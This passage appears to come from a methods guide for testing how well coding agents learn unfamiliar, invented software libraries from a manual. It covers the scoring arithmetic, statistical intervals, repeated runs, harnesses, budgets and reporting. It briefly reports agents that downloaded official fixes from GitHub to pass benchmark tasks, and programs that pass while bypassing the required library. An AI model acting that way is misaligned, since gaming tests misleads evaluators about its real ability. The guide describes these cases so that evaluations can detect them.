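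The agent attempts each task with and without the manual, in a new session each time. The library is not installed on the agent's machine in either condition, so the manual is the only difference between them. The team runs the finished programs elsewhere. A third condition with the library installed would show how much more the agent learns by running code.

The agent also has to work offline. Liu and Han (2026, *What Does a Harness Buy?*) gave agents web access in early runs on SWE-bench Verified, and the agents downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. In a library test, web access would mainly spoil the closed-book runs on the familiar library, because the agent could look up the library's manual.

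In every condition, the prompt names the library and asks the agent to use it. A call monitor records whether the program calls the library, and the team reruns each passing program after changing the relevant rule. The data-table study by Ma and colleagues showed that an agent's own account can't replace these checks.

With little extra work, the team can add another control by giving the agent a manual of the same length for a different invented library. If the score stays near its closed-book level, the improvement with the right manual comes from that manual's content rather than from a longer prompt or a general reminder to use libraries.

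### Three quantities from four scores

Suppose the agent gets these scores:

| Library | Without manual | With manual |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 88% |
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 62% |

If $F$ is the score on the familiar library and $U$ the score on the unfamiliar one, then

$$\text{learning gain} = U_{\text{manual}} - U_{\text{none}} = 62 - 10 = 52 \text{ points},$$

$$\text{recall advantage} = F_{\text{none}} - U_{\text{none}} = 80 - 10 = 70 \text{ points},$$

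$$\text{remaining familiarity gap} = F_{\text{manual}} - U_{\text{manual}} = 88 - 62 = 26 \text{ points}.$$

The learning gain is how much the manual helps with the unfamiliar library. The recall advantage estimates how much the agent benefits from already knowing a library when it has nothing to read. The remaining gap is the part of that benefit that reading the manual doesn't replace.

Without a manual, the agent scores 78 points lower on the unfamiliar library than it does on the familiar library with a manual. Giving it the unfamiliar library's manual raises its score by 52 points, which closes two-thirds of that gap. This fraction is useful for comparing agents whose closed-book scores differ.

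The average can hide where the gap is. Suppose the agent with the manual scores 92% on direct tasks and 84% on transfer items for the familiar library, but 80% and 44% for the unfamiliar one. The averages are still 88% and 62%, but the gap is 12 points on direct tasks and 40 on transfer items. The agent has therefore learned to write the unfamiliar library's calls much better than it has learned the library's rules.

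### Removing programs that bypass the library

Suppose each condition has 200 tasks and the agent attempts each task once. Some passing programs don't depend on the library, and the team counts these as failures.

| Condition | Passed | Bypassed the library | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, without manual | 160 | 10 | 75% |
| Familiar, with manual | 176 | 10 | 83% |
| Unfamiliar, without manual | 20 | 16 | 2% |
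| Unfamiliar, with manual | 124 | 24 | 50% |

The learning gain falls from 52 points to 48, the recall advantage rises from 70 to 73, and the remaining gap grows from 26 to 33. Most of the closed-book successes on the unfamiliar library came from ordinary code that didn't use the library, so the agent could hardly use it without the manual.

If the 24 bypasses were excluded from the last row instead of counted as failures, the score would be 100 passes out of 176, or 57%. That would overstate the agent's performance, because the remaining tasks are the ones where it chose to use the library. But an agent that bypasses `merge` may still know the rule for `merge`, so the team should publish the scores before and after the correction and rerun the bypassed tasks with a stricter instruction.

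### What other results would mean

| Familiar, without manual | Familiar, with manual | Unfamiliar, without manual | Unfamiliar, with manual | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 10% | 86% | The agent learns the new library almost as well as it knows the old one |
| 80% | 88% | 10% | 14% | The agent gets little from the manual, or the manual leaves something out |
| 80% | 88% | 55% | 70% | The agent has seen the library, can guess it or can do without it |
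| 25% | 85% | 10% | 80% | The agent doesn't know the "familiar" library |
| 80% | 65% | 10% | 45% | The manuals contain errors or distract the agent |
| 30% | 35% | 5% | 25% | The tasks are hard whatever the library |
| 99% | 99% | 10% | 98% | The tasks are too easy to show a gap |

The learning gain alone would be misleading in several of these cases. In the fourth row it is 70 points, but the recall advantage is only 15, so the pair is weak evidence about familiarity. In the third row the gain is 15 points, partly because the agent started at 55%.

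Some rows need another test. For a result like 10% and 14%, the team can give the same manual to a stronger agent or a programmer. If the agent or programmer also fails, the manual or the tasks are probably at fault. For a closed-book score of 55%, the team should first remove bypasses. If the score stays high, the team can check for a leak by asking about details it planted in the library.

### Why 200 tasks can count as 42

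An agent's results on tasks from the same library tend to be correlated. If the agent misreads the rule for `merge`, it may fail every task that needs `merge`, and if a library's manual is unusually clear, it may pass nearly every task for that library. The team therefore learns less about unfamiliar libraries in general from 20 tasks in one library than from one task in each of 20 libraries.

Statisticians measure this with the within-group correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if results within a library are no more alike than results from different libraries, and 1 if all of a library's tasks pass or fail together. For $n$ tasks in equal groups of $m$, the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information is

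$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 10 libraries of 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.2,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{200}{1+19\times 0.2} = \frac{200}{4.8} \approx 42.$$

At a pass rate of 50%, the 95% interval is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

which is about 7 points either side for 200 independent tasks and about 15 for 42. Adding libraries helps much more than adding tasks:

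| Libraries | Tasks per library | Total tasks | Equivalent independent tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 42 | ±15 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 | ±12 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 | ±9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 | ±14 points |

The value of 0.2 is a reasonable assumption. Most within-group correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which discusses experiments on whole classes of students. For AI agents, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found correlations of 0.08 to 0.155 between sessions in the same code repository, though these were for measures of behaviour, not pass rates.

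*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, estimates a far higher correlation, about 0.9, between questions generated from the same expert rule. It calculates that its roughly 5,200 questions, generated from 118 rules, provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, which widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5 points.

That correlation looks too high. At 0.9, a model would get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right for most rules, but the average model scored at least 90% or at most 10% on only 18.8% of them. The standard deviation of scores between rules was 22 points, which suggests a correlation nearer 0.2 and an interval of about 4 points either side. That interval would still be three times as wide as one calculated without grouping the questions by rule.

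The team can estimate the correlation from its own results. It can also treat each library as a single observation, which avoids the formula and is simpler for the three quantities.

### Intervals for the learning gain

Suppose the 10 unfamiliar libraries have learning gains of 70, 61, 58, 55, 54, 52, 49, 46, 41 and 34 points. Their average, $\bar g$, is 52 and their standard deviation, $s$, is 10.2. For $L$ libraries, the 95% interval is

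$$\bar g \pm t_{L-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt L} = 52 \pm 2.26\times\frac{10.2}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 52 \pm 7.$$

The multiplier $t_{L-1}$ is larger than 1.96 because ten libraries give only a rough estimate of the spread. With three libraries and the same spread, the multiplier would be 4.30 and the interval would be plus or minus 25 points. A team that can build only three pairs should present its results as case studies.

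This calculation compares the same tasks with and without the manual, so differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models and gives a formula that also accounts for groups of related questions. On one reading test, accounting for these groups tripled the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average.

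The remaining gap is harder to measure because the two libraries in a pair have different tasks. If the gap varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, its interval would be 26 ± 14 points. The data would then show that a gap exists, but not whether it is nearer 12 points or 40.

To compare the learning gains of two agents, the team needs roughly

$$L = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

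libraries, where $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $s$ is now the standard deviation of the difference between the two agents' gains. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If $s$ is 10 points, a 10-point difference takes about 8 libraries and a 5-point difference about 31. With numbers this small, it is safer to add two or three more.

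Standard formulas can give confidence intervals that are too narrow in evaluations of this size. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When related questions came in groups, the intervals were still too narrow even with formulas that accounted for the grouping. Intervals from a Bayesian model that estimated both the overall score and the differences between groups contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

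The simulations favoured that Bayesian model somewhat, because the researchers generated the data from the same kind of model, so the simulations are stronger evidence against the usual formulas than for this replacement. A small team doesn't have to write the calculations itself, because Bowyer and colleagues provide Python code for the Bayesian intervals, and *evalci* (2026) describes a package for paired comparisons and grouped questions.

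### Repeating each session

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 task attempts on SWE-bench Verified, running each setup ten times on 500 tasks. Even with that many tasks, the pass rates of a setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, didn't make the results repeatable.

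Detecting small improvements takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results*, a September 2026 study of coding agents, cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. The study itself used 52 runs of a single task for each pairing it tested.

Repeated sessions also show how reliably an agent applies what it has learned. An agent that averages 62% might solve the same 62% of tasks every time, or it might have a 62% chance on every task. In the second case, it would solve only $0.62^5$, or about 9%, of the tasks in all five sessions. Real agents fall between these two cases. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 34.4%, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, and solved 15.5% all five times.

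But more repeats can't make up for too few libraries. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting variation between repeats separately from variation between questions.

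Five sessions per task seem a reasonable compromise. Ten pairs of libraries, with 20 tasks for each library, two conditions and five sessions, make 4,000 sessions. In LibraryDesignBench, programs written with human-made libraries cost an average of 24 cents each. At that rate, the total would be about $960. Frontier agents could cost several times as much, but building the libraries would probably still cost more.

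### Choosing a harness

Switching harnesses often changes scores no more than rerunning the same harness does. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the result of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as a rerun. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

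Particular combinations of model and harness can still affect scores a lot. In Liu and Han's experiments, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points above one of the others. Orlanski and colleagues found that libraries designed by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 47.5 when the model worked in mini-SWE-agent and 39.9 in Claude Code. For GPT-6 Astra, two harnesses differed by only one point.

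Claude Code and OpenCode automatically shorten long conversations, and in a library test the shortened version could lose a rule from the manual. The team can reduce this risk by keeping the manual in a file that the agent can reopen.

The team should use one harness for all four conditions, then repeat part of the test in a second harness. A 6-point difference in learning gain between harnesses is not good evidence of a harness effect if two runs of the same harness differ by 5 points. The agent and the grader also need the same software versions. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a mismatch made the grader crash on 13 runs.

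### Setting a budget

Scores also depend on how much work the agent is allowed to do. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The team should set the same limits on tokens, time and cost in all four conditions.

Equal token limits can still be unfair, because reading a manual uses tokens that closed-book runs can use on the program. The limit should be high enough that few runs reach it. LibraryDesignBench also limited time and cost, and only 1.7% of its runs were unfinished.

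*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting results at several compute budgets. Suppose the remaining gap is 26 points with a limit of 200,000 tokens, 15 with a million and 14 with five million. Nearly half of the 26-point gap would then be due to the low limit, because the agent could work out the unfamiliar library when given more tokens. Raising the limit beyond a million would make little difference.

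### Testing people on the same tasks

A human baseline can show whether the tasks are reasonable and whether the two libraries are equally hard. The team could recruit programmers who know neither library, perhaps because they usually work in another language, and give them the same manuals. Half should start with the familiar library and half with the invented one, so that practice doesn't favour either.

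*DiagnosticIQ* set its human baseline by giving nine engineering practitioners 40 questions each. They averaged 45%, but individual scores ranged from 25% to 67.5%, so with such a small panel the average is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Practitioners who reported experience with the most common equipment did no better than the rest.

There were 12 questions that nobody on that panel could answer, although the experts who wrote the rules had labelled them all as entry-level. The benchmark's researchers take this as evidence that the questions need specialist knowledge. It could also mean that some questions are unclear or have a wrong answer marked as correct. If no programmer solves a library task with the manual, the team should check the task before counting failures against the agents.

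### Publishing the test without using it up

The team can write a program that generates libraries, manuals and tasks, and publish it with a few sample libraries while keeping the libraries used for scoring private. This lets other researchers check the method without leaking the test. The team can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them, so that others can verify the files are the originals when the team later releases them.

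The program that Liu and colleagues used to build NovelAPIBench is public and draws its tasks from public libraries, so anyone who runs it can produce much the same tasks. An invented library can stay private because the team chooses the random settings that determine its rules.

If the generator is public, a developer could use it to produce thousands of practice libraries and train a model on them. The model would become good at this particular kind of library, but its closed-book scores would stay low because it had never seen the private libraries. To detect this, the team can keep some types of rule out of the public generator and compare the model's scores on the public and withheld types.

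The private libraries also become less reliable with use, because every test of a commercial model exposes them to the model's developer. The team should retire each library after a fixed period, or sooner if closed-book scores rise or a model reproduces one of its arbitrary details. It can then publish the retired tasks and the agents' programs for others to study.

### Can two libraries be equally hard?

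The familiar and unfamiliar libraries probably won't match exactly in difficulty, because two libraries can have the same number of functions and rules while one has rules that are easier to understand. The learning gain doesn't depend on this match, since it compares results on the same tasks using only the unfamiliar library. An unusually hard library can still lower the gain.

The remaining gap depends on the match, so the team should measure how much it varies with the choice of partner. It could invent three partners for the same familiar library. If the agent scores 54%, 62% and 70% on them with their manuals, the gap is 34, 26 or 18 points. A 5-point difference between two agents tested on different partners could easily be due to the choice of partner.

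A disguised copy of the familiar library, with new names but the same rules, can also help. Suppose the agent with the manual scores 88% on the original, 84% on the disguised copy and 62% on the invented library. Losing the familiar names accounts for 4 points of the 26-point gap between the original and the invented library. The other 22 come from the new behaviour or from a difference in difficulty.

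Human newcomers can help separate those two explanations. If they score 80% on the familiar library and 73% on the invented one, about 7 points of the agent's gap may come from difficulty. This correction is rough, since a rule that confuses people may be easy for an agent. Without this check, if the invented library seems harder, the remaining gap is best treated as an upper estimate.

### Are invented libraries too unnatural?

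A library that nobody uses may have strange rules, and its manual may be far clearer than real documentation. The strange rules could make the results understate how well an agent learns real libraries, while the clear manual could make them overstate it.

The team can make the libraries more natural by giving every rule a practical purpose. For example, `merge` could keep the higher price for items on sale in both lists, which could stop a shop from combining two discounts. Keeping the higher price for items whose names start with a vowel would be new but pointless. Programmers outside the team could review the libraries and point out rules that no sensible designer would choose.

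Some artificiality is useful, because agents can easily guess how a library works if it follows every convention. An unnatural test can also reveal differences between agents that ordinary tests miss. Sharma and colleagues found such differences when they tested six agents on rare languages, but their result doesn't prove that the better agents would also learn a company's private library faster.

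The best check on the invented libraries is to add a few real ones that are recent or private. These have no matched partner, but the team can still measure the learning gain. If the agents rank in a similar order on real and invented libraries, the invented ones probably measure something useful. If not, the team should rely more on the real libraries to predict how agents will do at work.

### Reporting checklist

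A report on such a test should include:

- The exact model, harness, reasoning setting and test dates.
- How the team matched the libraries, with the manuals' lengths and separate results for every pair.
- What the agent could reach in each condition, including the network, source code and built-in help.
- All four scores before and after removing bypasses, and how the team detected them.
- The learning gain, recall advantage and remaining gap, with separate figures for direct tasks and transfer items.
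- The number of libraries as well as tasks, the within-library correlation, and intervals that allow for it.
- The number of sessions per task, and the share of tasks that the agent solved every time.
- Limits on tokens, time and cost, and the share of runs that reached them.
- Results from a second harness, next to a plain rerun of the first.
- The number of people in any human baseline, their experience, and the tools and time they had.
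- Every task that the team changed or removed after seeing results, with the reason.
- What the team has published, what it is withholding, and when it will retire the private libraries.
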